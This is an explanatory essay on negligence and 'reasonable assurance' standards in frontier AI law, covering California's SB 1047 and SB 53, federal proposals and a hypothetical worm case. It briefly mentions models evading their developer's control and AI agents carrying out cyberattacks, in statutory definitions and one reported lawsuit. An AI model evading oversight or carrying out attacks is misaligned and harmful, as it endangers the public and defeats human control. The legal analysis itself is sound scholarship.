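# Duty of care and reasonable assurance of safety in frontier AI law

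## The legal terms: duty, standard of care and assurance

Frontier AI law is the body of statutes, bills and court-made rules that apply to companies training the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Much of the dispute over it concerns how safe a developer must make a model, and how sure the developer must be of that, before other people can use it. Lawmakers have tried "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, and "reasonable assurance", a similar phrase that regulates something different. California's SB 1047 used "reasonable assurance" until legislators replaced it with "reasonable care" in August 2024, a month before the governor vetoed the bill. Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, though senators had begun to discuss a "duty of care" for developers.

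Frontier developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Statutes usually identify them by the computing power used to train their models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations (reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a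 cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The cyberattack clause therefore doesn't cover a person who directs a model to write a computer worm, however much damage the worm does. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks its AI agents had carried out.

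### The four elements of negligence

Tort law lets people who have suffered a wrongful injury sue for compensation. In the United States it is mostly state law, made mostly by judges rather than legislatures. Negligence is the tort that matters most here because it applies even without an AI statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) stress in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone, including AI developers, already owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's persons or property.

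In one of their hypothetical cases, a company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to build a worm that he could not have built otherwise, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage. If some of that damage were to a hospital's scanners and the hospital sued, it would ordinarily have to prove all four elements listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

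- **Duty.** The company owed the hospital an obligation to take care.
- **Breach.** The company's conduct fell short of that obligation.
- **Causation.** The damage would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between the two was direct enough for a court to hold the company responsible. Injuries that nobody could reasonably have anticipated usually fail here.
- **Damage.** The hospital suffered a loss of a kind the law recognises. Ruined scanners qualify. Revenue from cancelled appointments, with no physical damage behind it, is a harder claim, since courts have been less willing to compensate purely economic loss.

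Other common-law countries use much the same list. The Supreme Court of Canada's version, which the UBC Wiki quotes, names the "duty of care" and the "standard of care" in separate elements. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how existing English law applies to new technology. The taskforce saw no conceptual reason why negligence principles could not cover harm from AI, though it expected outcomes to depend heavily on the facts.

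### Whether there is a duty, and how much care it demands

People often use "duty of care" to mean both the duty itself and the standard of care, which is how much care the duty demands. A judge decides, as a matter of law, whether the company owed the hospital any duty. The jury normally decides whether the company met the standard of care, and Steenson (2023), in the *Mississippi Law Journal*, quotes the rule that juries decide this whenever "reasonable minds can differ" about it.

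For most physical harm, the duty question is easy. The Restatement (Third) of Torts is an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 7, as set out in the law firm Whitfield & Eddy's *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care. A court may deny or modify that duty only in exceptional cases, on a stated principle or policy. But a Restatement is not binding until a state's courts adopt it, as Iowa's did in 2009. Until then, Iowa courts had decided whether a duty existed by weighing the relationship between the parties, the foreseeability of the harm and public policy. Afterwards, as Smith (2023) explains in a student note on Iowa law, they presumed a general duty and left foreseeability out of the duty question.

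The Arizona Supreme Court, by contrast, rejected the Restatement's framework in *Quiroz v. Alcoa*, where the plaintiffs sued an employer over asbestos fibres that workers had carried home on their clothes. The court required plaintiffs to prove a duty in every negligence case and held that the employer owed the public no duty regarding this exposure. When a court finds no duty, the claim fails before a jury can consider how careful the defendant was.

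The hospital could meet the same obstacle, because a criminal, rather than the company, would have directly caused the damage. A New Hampshire court faced the general form of this problem when a tenant sued her landlord after a sexual assault, in a case reprinted in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*. Everyone must take reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risk, but private persons have no general duty to protect others from crimes by third parties. The hospital would argue that the release itself was the risky act, while the company would argue that the harm came from a stranger's crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that many courts would entertain such a suit, since AI companies acknowledge that misuse could happen. They expect states to diverge, however, as states have over the liability of gun manufacturers for mass shootings.

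The standard of care that a duty imposes can vary with the defendant. Motorists owe pedestrians reasonable care, while doctors must meet the standard of care and prudence that prevails in their profession, which the Congressional Research Service describes as stricter. Under section 3 of the same Restatement, as given in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, the primary factors in judging whether someone took reasonable care are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would reduce the risk.

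So a statute declaring that frontier developers owe a duty of care would settle whether the duty exists, which would be useful in a state like Arizona. It would leave open how much care they owe, to whom, and who may enforce it. The Senate talks show that the phrase can also be used far outside private lawsuits, its usual setting. Reuters, in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), cited a Senate aide and a lobbyist as saying that the idea under debate would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would then answer to an official before any injury occurred, without the need for a plaintiff. European drafters combined the duty and the standard in a single definition. The EU's AI Liability Directive, a proposal that the European Commission abandoned in early 2025, defined a duty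 of care as "a required standard of conduct", as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability*.

### Conduct, outcome and evidence

A legislature can base a safety rule on whether the developer took care, whether harm occurred, or whether the evidence gives good reason to believe the model is safe.

Negligence law regulates conduct. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not in itself negligent. It could be negligent to drive at night well above the speed limit on a winding residential road. A driver who does that and hits nobody is as careless as one who hits a child, but only the second will face a negligence suit. Strict liability focuses more on the outcome. Someone injured by a defective product can recover from the seller without proving carelessness, but must still prove that the product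 was defective.

Courts that hear injury claims are less familiar with a rule about evidence, which makes the release of a model depend on what the developer has good reason to believe about it. A developer whose conduct is exemplary might run every known test, find nothing alarming, and still lack good grounds for confidence, because the tests are too weak to reveal what a determined criminal could get out of the model.

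"Reasonable care" is therefore a standard for conduct, the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. "Reasonable assurance", as AI bills use it, is about evidence. It requires grounds good enough to justify confidence, short of certainty, that a stated safety condition is met. The phrase was in use before SB 1047. Auditors give reasonable assurance about company accounts, American nuclear regulators must find it before they license a reactor to operate, and makers of the highest-risk medical devices must show it to get them approved.

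The two standards overlap, because gathering evidence is part of taking care. A jury could find that a developer was careless to release a model with little evidence of its safety. Negligence law also considers the severity of harm, so when thousands of lives are at stake, even a small likelihood of harm could make such a release unreasonable. Read that way, the standard of care comes close to an assurance standard. The two probably still differ in how they treat ignorance. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a plaintiff arguing negligence will struggle to show that a reasonable developer would have withheld it, whereas under an assurance standard the same ignorance counts against the developer.

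In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature declares that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This is a statement of intent, and the operative sections impose no general duty of care. They require developers to write, follow and publish safety protocols, to report incidents and not to mislead.

### One release under three systems

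Change the facts of the worm case so that the company is less obviously at fault. In March its testers make 400 attempts to get working worm code past the model's safeguards, and three succeed. Engineers patch the three weaknesses. Nobody repeats the full test. The company wants to release in April, and in October a criminal will find a fourth weakness. (All the numbers are invented.)

Under prior approval, which Van der Merwe and colleagues call a licensing regime, the company may not release its model until an authority consents. The company files its results in March and must satisfy the authority. Officials can ask who the testers were, whether they tried as hard as a criminal would, and why nobody reran the test after the patch. If the answers are weak, the company cannot release the model, even though no one has shown it to be dangerous. Every gap in the evidence counts against the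 company, including gaps that more testing would have shown to be harmless. Officials must also be able to judge the answers, and companies will likely know far more about their models than any regulator does. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments before or at release, but does not require anyone's consent.

Suppose instead that the law imposes a duty and relies on audits and enforcement to check it. The company decides for itself to release the model in April. It must follow its safety protocol and keep records, and in June an auditor reads them or a regulator requests proof. The company has to produce its evidence, but to get a penalty the regulator ordinarily has to prove a violation. It can do so months before the criminal makes his discovery. What it must prove depends on the wording of the standard. If the statute requires reasonable care, the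 regulator must persuade a court that a reasonable developer would have repeated the test. If it requires reasonable assurance, the regulator can make the simpler argument that without a repeat the company had no adequate ground for believing that the patch worked. Either way, the public has been exposed since April, and if the company published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, an order in June can't recover them.

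A draft bill that Anthropic proposed, and was circulating among lawmakers in October 2026, takes an intermediate approach. The Straits Times reported that it would let the federal government block a model's release or use, but only with a judge's approval and only for an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. Developers would not need permission by default, and the government would have to go to court to stop a release in advance.

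If the law only imposes liability after harm, the company doesn't have to convince anyone in March, April or June that its model is safe. After October, the hospital must first find out that an AI model was involved and which one it was, and victims of cybercrime may never learn this. It must then prove all four elements on the usual civil standard of more likely than not. The company will offer its 400 tests in defence, and some years later a jury will decide whether a reasonable developer would have released the model in April. If the criminal had never found the fourth weakness, no court would have examined that decision. Fathom objects that non-experts would be making a highly technical judgment, and so late that companies would learn little from the verdict about what reasonable care had come to mean by then. Van der Merwe and colleagues see some merit in the lateness, since a court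 can judge each case on its own facts without waiting for a regulator to update its rules, but they would still choose regulation if they had to pick one.

A country can use these systems together, and each then affects the other. Courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance is typically necessary to escape liability but not sufficient, unless the legislature has provided otherwise. If the June auditor had recorded that nobody repeated the test, the hospital's lawyers would want that report.

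## What "reasonable assurance" required in California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it, plus other harms of comparable gravity. Legislators rewrote the safety standard three times between March and August. Many of the surrounding duties stayed in the bill throughout, so comparing the drafts shows fairly clearly how the words "reasonable assurance", which legislators later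 removed, affected what the bill required.

### From excluding a possibility to giving assurance

The March 20 version of the bill required developers to consider, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination," according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2. A developer could make the determination if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a "hazardous capability" or might come close to having one. It had to allow for a reasonable safety margin and for changes that other people might make to the model after training. A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause one of the listed harms and that harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. This included capabilities that would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned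 the model (trained it further on new data) to bring them out.

That test was demanding because developers had to rule out the possibility and near misses as well. A developer that failed it could still proceed, but had to protect the model from theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, and test the model after training. It had to refrain from training or release only if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that someone would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The standard for proceeding was therefore looser than the standard for escaping most of the duties. The bill also excused developers who decided in good faith, but wrongly, that a model passed the test, provided they reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until they complied.

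The June 5 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced the language about excluding possibilities with "reasonable assurance". The determination had become a "limited duty exemption". To claim it, a developer had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The text also added a definition, under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

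The definition only rules out the highest levels of certainty as a requirement. It sets no minimum, so a developer could not tell from it whether 60%, 90% or 99% confidence would be enough.

Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed what the developer had to be assured of. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a hearing on June 18, proposed to abolish the exemption and require every developer of a covered model to write a protocol. Compliance with that protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model "that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The protocol also had to identify specific tests and specific results sufficient to give this assurance about the model and its copies and modified versions, which the bill called derivatives.

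The committee's amendment replaced the capability test with one based only on risk. A model that could help design a pathogen has a hazardous capability wherever it is, but the risk may still be small if the developer keeps it on secure servers, blocks dangerous requests and gives access only to a few vetted laboratories. Such a model could never have qualified for the June 5 exemption, though it could have met the June 18 standard. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the protocol in the June 5 text already let developers rely on safeguards instead of showing that the capability was absent.

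### A level of confidence and a level of risk

The June 18 wording contains two standards. "Unreasonable risk" limits how dangerous a model may be, and "reasonable assurance" is how confident the developer must be that the model is within that limit. The bill gave no number for either.

Suppose that an annual risk of critical harm above 1 in 10,000 counts as unreasonable. A developer believes that its model sits exactly at the limit. If the developer is wrong, perhaps because its testers missed a way around the safeguards, the annual risk is really 1 in 100. The overall risk is an average of the two cases, weighted by the developer's confidence:

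- At 60% confidence: (0.60 × 0.0001) + (0.40 × 0.01) = 0.00406, or about 0.4% a year.
- At 99% confidence: (0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.000199, or about 0.02% a year.

A developer with 60% confidence is therefore running about 40 times the permitted risk, and one with 99% confidence about twice the permitted risk. Tightening the limit would barely reduce the less confident developer's risk. If the law allowed only 1 in 100,000 and the developer were 60% confident of meeting that limit, the overall risk would still be about 0.4%, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the developer is mistaken. Raising confidence to 99.9% under the original limit would reduce the overall risk to about 0.011%.

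When a mistake would be far worse than the permitted risk, most of the protection comes from the level of confidence required, which the June definition left open.

Whether "assurance" adds a second layer to the limit on unreasonable risk depends on what "risk" means. If it means the risk estimated from the available evidence, then the risk is 0.4% on the developer's own evidence, which is over the limit, so the model already poses an unreasonable risk and "assurance" adds nothing. If it means a fact about the model that tests can only estimate, the law has to address confidence in the estimate separately. SB 1047 never defined "unreasonable risk", so a court could have read it either way.

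### The bill that passed

The Assembly passed the final text on August 28, 2024, and the Senate on August 29. By then "reasonable care" had replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout. As enrolled, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations of computing power costing over $100 million, and to versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million.

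The duties began before training. A developer had to have reasonable cybersecurity, strong enough for the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-resourced adversaries. It had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety protocol, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol each year and publish it with redactions. The protocol's requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The protocol also had to set out a testing procedure, explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, and describe when the developer would order a full shutdown.

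The developer had further duties before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. These duties therefore also covered internal use, such as having the model write the company's own software. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards, and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to the model.

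Section 22603(c) then prohibited a developer from releasing the model, or putting it to such use, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Because the prohibition does not mention care, a developer that had done everything a careful company would do could still violate its literal terms if the risk turned out to be unreasonable. A court might well have softened the rule by asking what the developer could have known at the time, but nothing in the bill required it to.

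For the duties that did depend on reasonable care, section 22606(b) listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
3. whether the protocol, as written and as carried out, was worse than, "comparable" to or better than what rivals with similarly powerful models had;
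4. how thoroughly the developer looked into the risks of critical harm, recorded and assessed them, and kept them under control.

Comparing a company with its rivals could help or hurt it. In the worm case, engineers patched three weaknesses in a model's safeguards and nobody repeated the full test. If every other developer also skipped the repeat, the company's protocol would be "comparable", and the third consideration would help it. Under an assurance standard, its rivals' practices would be irrelevant, because a test that was never run provides no confidence. The fourth consideration would still count against the company, and the bill left the court to decide how much weight each deserved, as courts usually do when judging care.

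The bill also required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The auditor had to report any noncompliance and assess the company's internal controls. The developer had to publish the report with redactions and give the attorney general the full version on request. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release and every year afterwards. Among other things, the statement had to assess the risk that following the protocol might not be enough to prevent critical harm. This written assessment of the remaining risk kept something of the idea of assurance. Developers also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.

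Only the attorney general could sue under these provisions, though the bill did not affect other legal claims. The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for any later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The $10 million is 2% of $500 million, the smallest amount of damage that counted as critical harm. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders, so a developer could lose more than the civil penalty.

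More importantly, the penalty would have applied only to a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A company that wrote a poor protocol and ignored it could not have incurred this penalty until harm had occurred or was imminent.

### The certificate that would have come before release

The June text would instead have required developers, from January 1, 2028, to have a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before using a covered model or offering it for commercial or public use. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors and set the accreditation standards.

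Before anyone outside the developer could use a model, the developer would have needed a certificate from a private auditor that the state had accredited to check compliance with the law. If the auditor was not persuaded that the protocol gave reasonable assurance, it could withhold the certificate and delay the release. This was close to requiring prior approval from a private firm. The Assembly committee said that the bill did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", which was strictly true because no official would have approved a model.

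The bill's audit requirement would also have given "reasonable assurance" a practical meaning, perhaps quite quickly and without a lawsuit, because auditors would have had to decide how much evidence was enough before signing. It is less clear whether that meaning would have been a good one. The developer would probably have paid the auditor, and stricter auditors might have found little work.

The enrolled bill moved mandatory audits two years earlier, but an audit could no longer delay a model's release. A bad report would have embarrassed the developer and informed the attorney general, but the model would have stayed on sale.

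### Whether a developer could have met the standard

Many opponents argued in some form that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (June 2024) said developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models, even before training began. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the trade association Chamber of Progress, complained that the same provision would make companies certify a model's safety before they had started testing it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which the Assembly committee quoted at length, called this a "catch-22", because a developer couldn't know whether a model qualified for the exemption without training it, and couldn't train it without knowing whether it qualified.

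They were right that it made little sense to certify a model that did not exist, and the committee removed the exemption partly for that reason. But they misjudged the consequence, because a developer without the exemption could still train its model if it adopted the safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* made a better argument, that few if any models would ever qualify for the exemption, since fine-tuning by outside experts could introduce almost any ability. That seems likely, and it would have meant that nearly every large developer had to follow the full set of rules, which is a burden but far from a ban on training.

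After the June amendments, researchers at Caltech complained in a letter that the bill demanded a "virtually impossible" level of confidence. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which quotes the letter, agrees that nobody could certify every possible use of a model as harmless. But it replies that the bill did not require this, because by the time of the letter the text expressly said that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The bill's wording supports Brookings' reading.

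But the reply only answers people who thought the bill demanded certainty. Representative Zoe Lofgren made a more careful objection in an August letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. She wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy, and that developers did not yet have standardized evaluations that could confirm "with confidence" that a system could cause a critical harm. If the available tests can't support much confidence in either direction, developers may be unable to meet even a standard well short of certainty. Brookings concedes much of this, noting that it is hard to elicit all of a frontier model's capabilities and that methods for doing so were still developing.

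A defender of the assurance standard could accept all of Lofgren's facts and draw the opposite conclusion. If nobody can become reasonably confident that a model won't help someone kill thousands of people, that looks like a reason to keep it off the market until somebody can. The disagreement was about who should bear the consequences of not knowing whether a model is safe. Lofgren's side thought it wrong to hold back a useful technology because the methods for measuring its risks were poor, and a strict reading of "reasonable assurance" would have required holding it back.

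Supporters mostly argued that the work was feasible. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies signed a statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harms and to adopt reasonable safeguards. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* pointed out that developers had already made a voluntary commitment at a summit in Seoul to evaluate their models for serious risks. This is decent evidence that companies could run tests, but much weaker evidence that the tests would justify confidence in a model's safety. By the time the employees' statement appeared in September, the bill no longer required such confidence.

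The bill's sponsors partly conceded the critics' point when they explained why "reasonable assurance" was dropped. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers could not foresee every potential harm. He added that "reasonable care" was the most common standard in tort law and made it clearer that the bill was about testing and reducing risk. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats, the bill's defenders used the same reasoning to argue that society should not wait for perfect information before acting.

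The change to "reasonable care" did not win over the bill's firmest opponents. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a letter of August 27, objected that developers would have to "provide 'reasonable care' that their models won't create harm". That phrasing fits assurance, since people take care but give assurances *that* something is so. The signatories used the new term but, perhaps unknowingly, criticized the old standard. Their deeper objection was to regulating the development of models at all, rather than their misuse, and rewording the standard could not have met it.

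### Whether the change weakened the bill

In June, SB 1047 required a developer's safety protocol to name the tests and results that would give reasonable assurance about the model's risk. The enrolled bill, from August, required the protocol to describe a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the risk was unreasonable. Under the amended text, the developer no longer had to commit in writing, before training began, to the results that would count as passing. Calvin gave a practical reason for part of this change. He said that testing is iterative and a developer may not know before training which tests it will need, so the amended bill required it to record the specific tests before release instead. But a company that picks its tests after seeing the model can choose ones it expects to pass.

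Developers that publish their models' weights gained the most from the softer wording. Brookings noted that committed users could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model's safety depends on such safeguards, it is hard to see how a developer could give reasonable assurance about modified copies. Under the softer wording, a developer accused of carelessness could have pointed to the benefits of open release or the precautions it took before publishing. It could still have lost, and Brookings thought a jury might find it unreasonable to release dangerous capabilities without restriction.

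Brookings judged that the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably meant less rigor in safety and more legal certainty. "Reasonable assurance" likely demanded more care and more confidence, but courts have applied "reasonable care" for hundreds of years. That seems about right, but the June bill left the required level of confidence undefined, so a cautious court might have read "reasonable assurance" as whatever would satisfy a reasonable developer, which is close to reasonable care. The change therefore removed the chance of a strict reading, though nobody can say how large that chance was.

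The enforcement amendments weakened the requirement more. Under the June text, the attorney general could seek civil penalties without waiting for harm. Calvin explained that after the August amendments, developers faced these penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Brookings called this the most significant amendment and reported that Anthropic had asked for it. But Brookings slightly overstated the change by saying that the attorney general could not sue at all until critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The enrolled text put no such condition on court orders, and ordinary injury or property damage was enough to trigger a penalty. By Calvin's account, existing California law would still have required a threat of irreparable injury for a court order, so in most cases the attorney general would have had to wait for some kind of danger.

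This would have removed most of the value of an assurance standard even if the words "reasonable assurance" had stayed in the bill. Such a standard is useful because it lets an authority act on missing evidence. If the authority can't penalize anyone for missing evidence until people are hurt or in imminent danger, the evidence will come up mainly in arguments about blame.

Other amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury for false certifications. The perjury clause had alarmed startup founders, some of whom feared prison for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings considered that fear unfounded, because perjury in California requires knowingly stating a falsehood, which excludes a wrong prediction made in good faith. Anthropic viewed the bill more favorably after the August changes and told the governor that its benefits likely outweighed its harms, Fortune (2024)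 reported, though the company remained wary of overly broad enforcement and expansive reporting requirements.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) doesn't mention reasonable care or reasonable assurance. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller and more specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so.

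Starting in 2027, a state agency could have adjusted the bill's computing threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. If a dangerous model could be trained for less than that, the bill would not have covered it.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This objection is less convincing against a law about weapons and cyberattacks, because a model that can help someone make a nerve agent is dangerous even if most customers use it to draft emails.

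Newsom's remaining objection was that any such law had to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, and had to keep pace with the technology. On the same day, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that a group of experts would help the state with this work, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Newsom nevertheless agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. A year later he signed SB 53, which required large developers to adopt them.

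## How a court decides whether a developer took reasonable care

The bill that Newsom vetoed would have left courts to work out what reasonable care means for a frontier developer, and they may have to do so anyway. By September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). No court appears to have decided after a trial whether the developer of a general-purpose model took reasonable care, so for now the best guide is a set of much older cases.

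The hospital's claim in the worm case helps show how they would apply, because the company's engineers patched the safeguards and the company then released its model without repeating the full test.

### Whether the company owed the hospital a duty

The hospital's claim doesn't fail just because it never bought or used the model. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, the general duty of care extends to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. The criminal's involvement is the bigger obstacle, even if the hospital argues that releasing the model created the danger.

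Courts usually ask whether harm of this general kind was foreseeable, and don't expect a defendant to have predicted the victim or the date. The hospital has a strong argument under that test, because the company's own testers had already produced working worm code.

Defendants argue for a narrower view of what a developer must foresee. In February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the killer's first account in June 2025, and its safety system had flagged conversations about gun violence, but the company had not told the police. Relatives, survivors, the school district and the provincial government brought 41 suits, which are before a federal court in California. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI answered that none of the account's more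 than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use had dropped from about 30 messages a day to about three. This reply is strong if OpenAI had to foresee that particular attack, but weak if it only had to foresee that a user flagged for talk of gun violence might shoot people. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and note that courts sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because liability seems unfair.

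OpenAI also denies that it had a duty to warn anyone. Psychotherapists in California can have a duty to protect people whom a patient threatens, and the husband of one victim wants the court to hold OpenAI to a similar duty. The company replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A ruling for OpenAI on this point would do little to weaken the hospital's complaint, which is about releasing a model with unchecked safeguards and doesn't depend on the company having known about any particular user.

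The hospital would probably fare worse under English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a non-binding statement in July 2026, which a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expects to be highly influential. According to Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, the taskforce accepts that the developer of a general-purpose model may owe a duty where a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm. But it thinks a duty unlikely where the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. People use such models in so many ways that a claimant may struggle to show that a particular use was foreseeable.

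For crimes by users, the taskforce considered an English rule under which someone who creates a "source of danger" can be responsible when another person misuses it. The taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a developer could fall under this rule by building a model without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm the model could do, but expected such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman notes that English courts have recently entertained some adventurous claims of this kind. In *Begum v. Maran*, the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a shipbroker had created a source of danger by selling a ship that it knew would probably go to Bangladesh's hazardous breaking yards. The firm still expects claims against developers of general-purpose models to be rare, because English judges are very reluctant to recognize a duty to an indeterminate class of people. The victims of a computer worm are such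 a class.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

If the court finds a duty, it next decides whether the company breached it. The Restatement (Third) lists three main factors for deciding this, which Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, had expressed as a formula decades earlier.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was partly to blame for the loss of its barge. The *Anna C* had broken loose from a Manhattan pier with nobody aboard and sunk. Hand reasoned that the owner had to guard against such an accident if the burden of doing so (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). He put no figures into the formula, but found that in a crowded wartime harbor it was fair to expect the owner to have an attendant on board during working hours.

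Precautions rarely remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is with how much risk a precaution removes. In this marginal form, a developer should take a precaution if

B < ΔP × L

where ΔP is the fall in probability that the precaution brings about. Suppose that a worm would do $500 million of damage, and that repeating the test would cut the chance of such an attack from 10 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000. The fall is 1 in 1,000, so the test is worth 0.001 × $500 million, or $500,000. Multiplying the loss by the whole original risk would give $5 million, which is ten times too much, because the company would still face nine-tenths of that risk after the test.

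Now let the estimate of the fall be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction:

- If the fall is really 1 in 10, the company should spend up to $50 million on the test.
- If it is 1 in 1,000, the company should spend up to $500,000.
- If it is 1 in 100,000, the company should spend up to $5,000.

The highest answer is 10,000 times the lowest, and honest experts could disagree by that much. Barges had broken loose often enough for a harbor judge to have some idea of the probability. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-built worms causing $500 million of damage, and the models change every few months.

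If the repeat test would have cost $100,000 in wages, and delaying the release for two weeks would have cost another $4 million in sales, the company would argue that both belong in B, for a total of $4.1 million. At that total, skipping the test was plainly careless only on the highest of the three estimates.

If the jury finds all three estimates equally plausible, the verdict could depend on how jurors combine them. Two of the estimates favor the company, so a juror who asks which answer is more likely than not would find it not negligent. A juror who averages the three estimated reductions in risk would get about 1 in 30, multiply that by $500 million to get nearly $17 million, and find the company negligent. An economist would use the average, but it comes almost entirely from the highest estimate, so the result could depend on whether the jury gave the most alarmed expert any credence.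 The law is unclear about which method jurors should use.

In practice, judges seldom give juries the formula. They tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, given what the company knew or should have known at the time. By the time of trial, jurors also know that the worm was real, which makes it hard to see it as the remote possibility it might have seemed in April.

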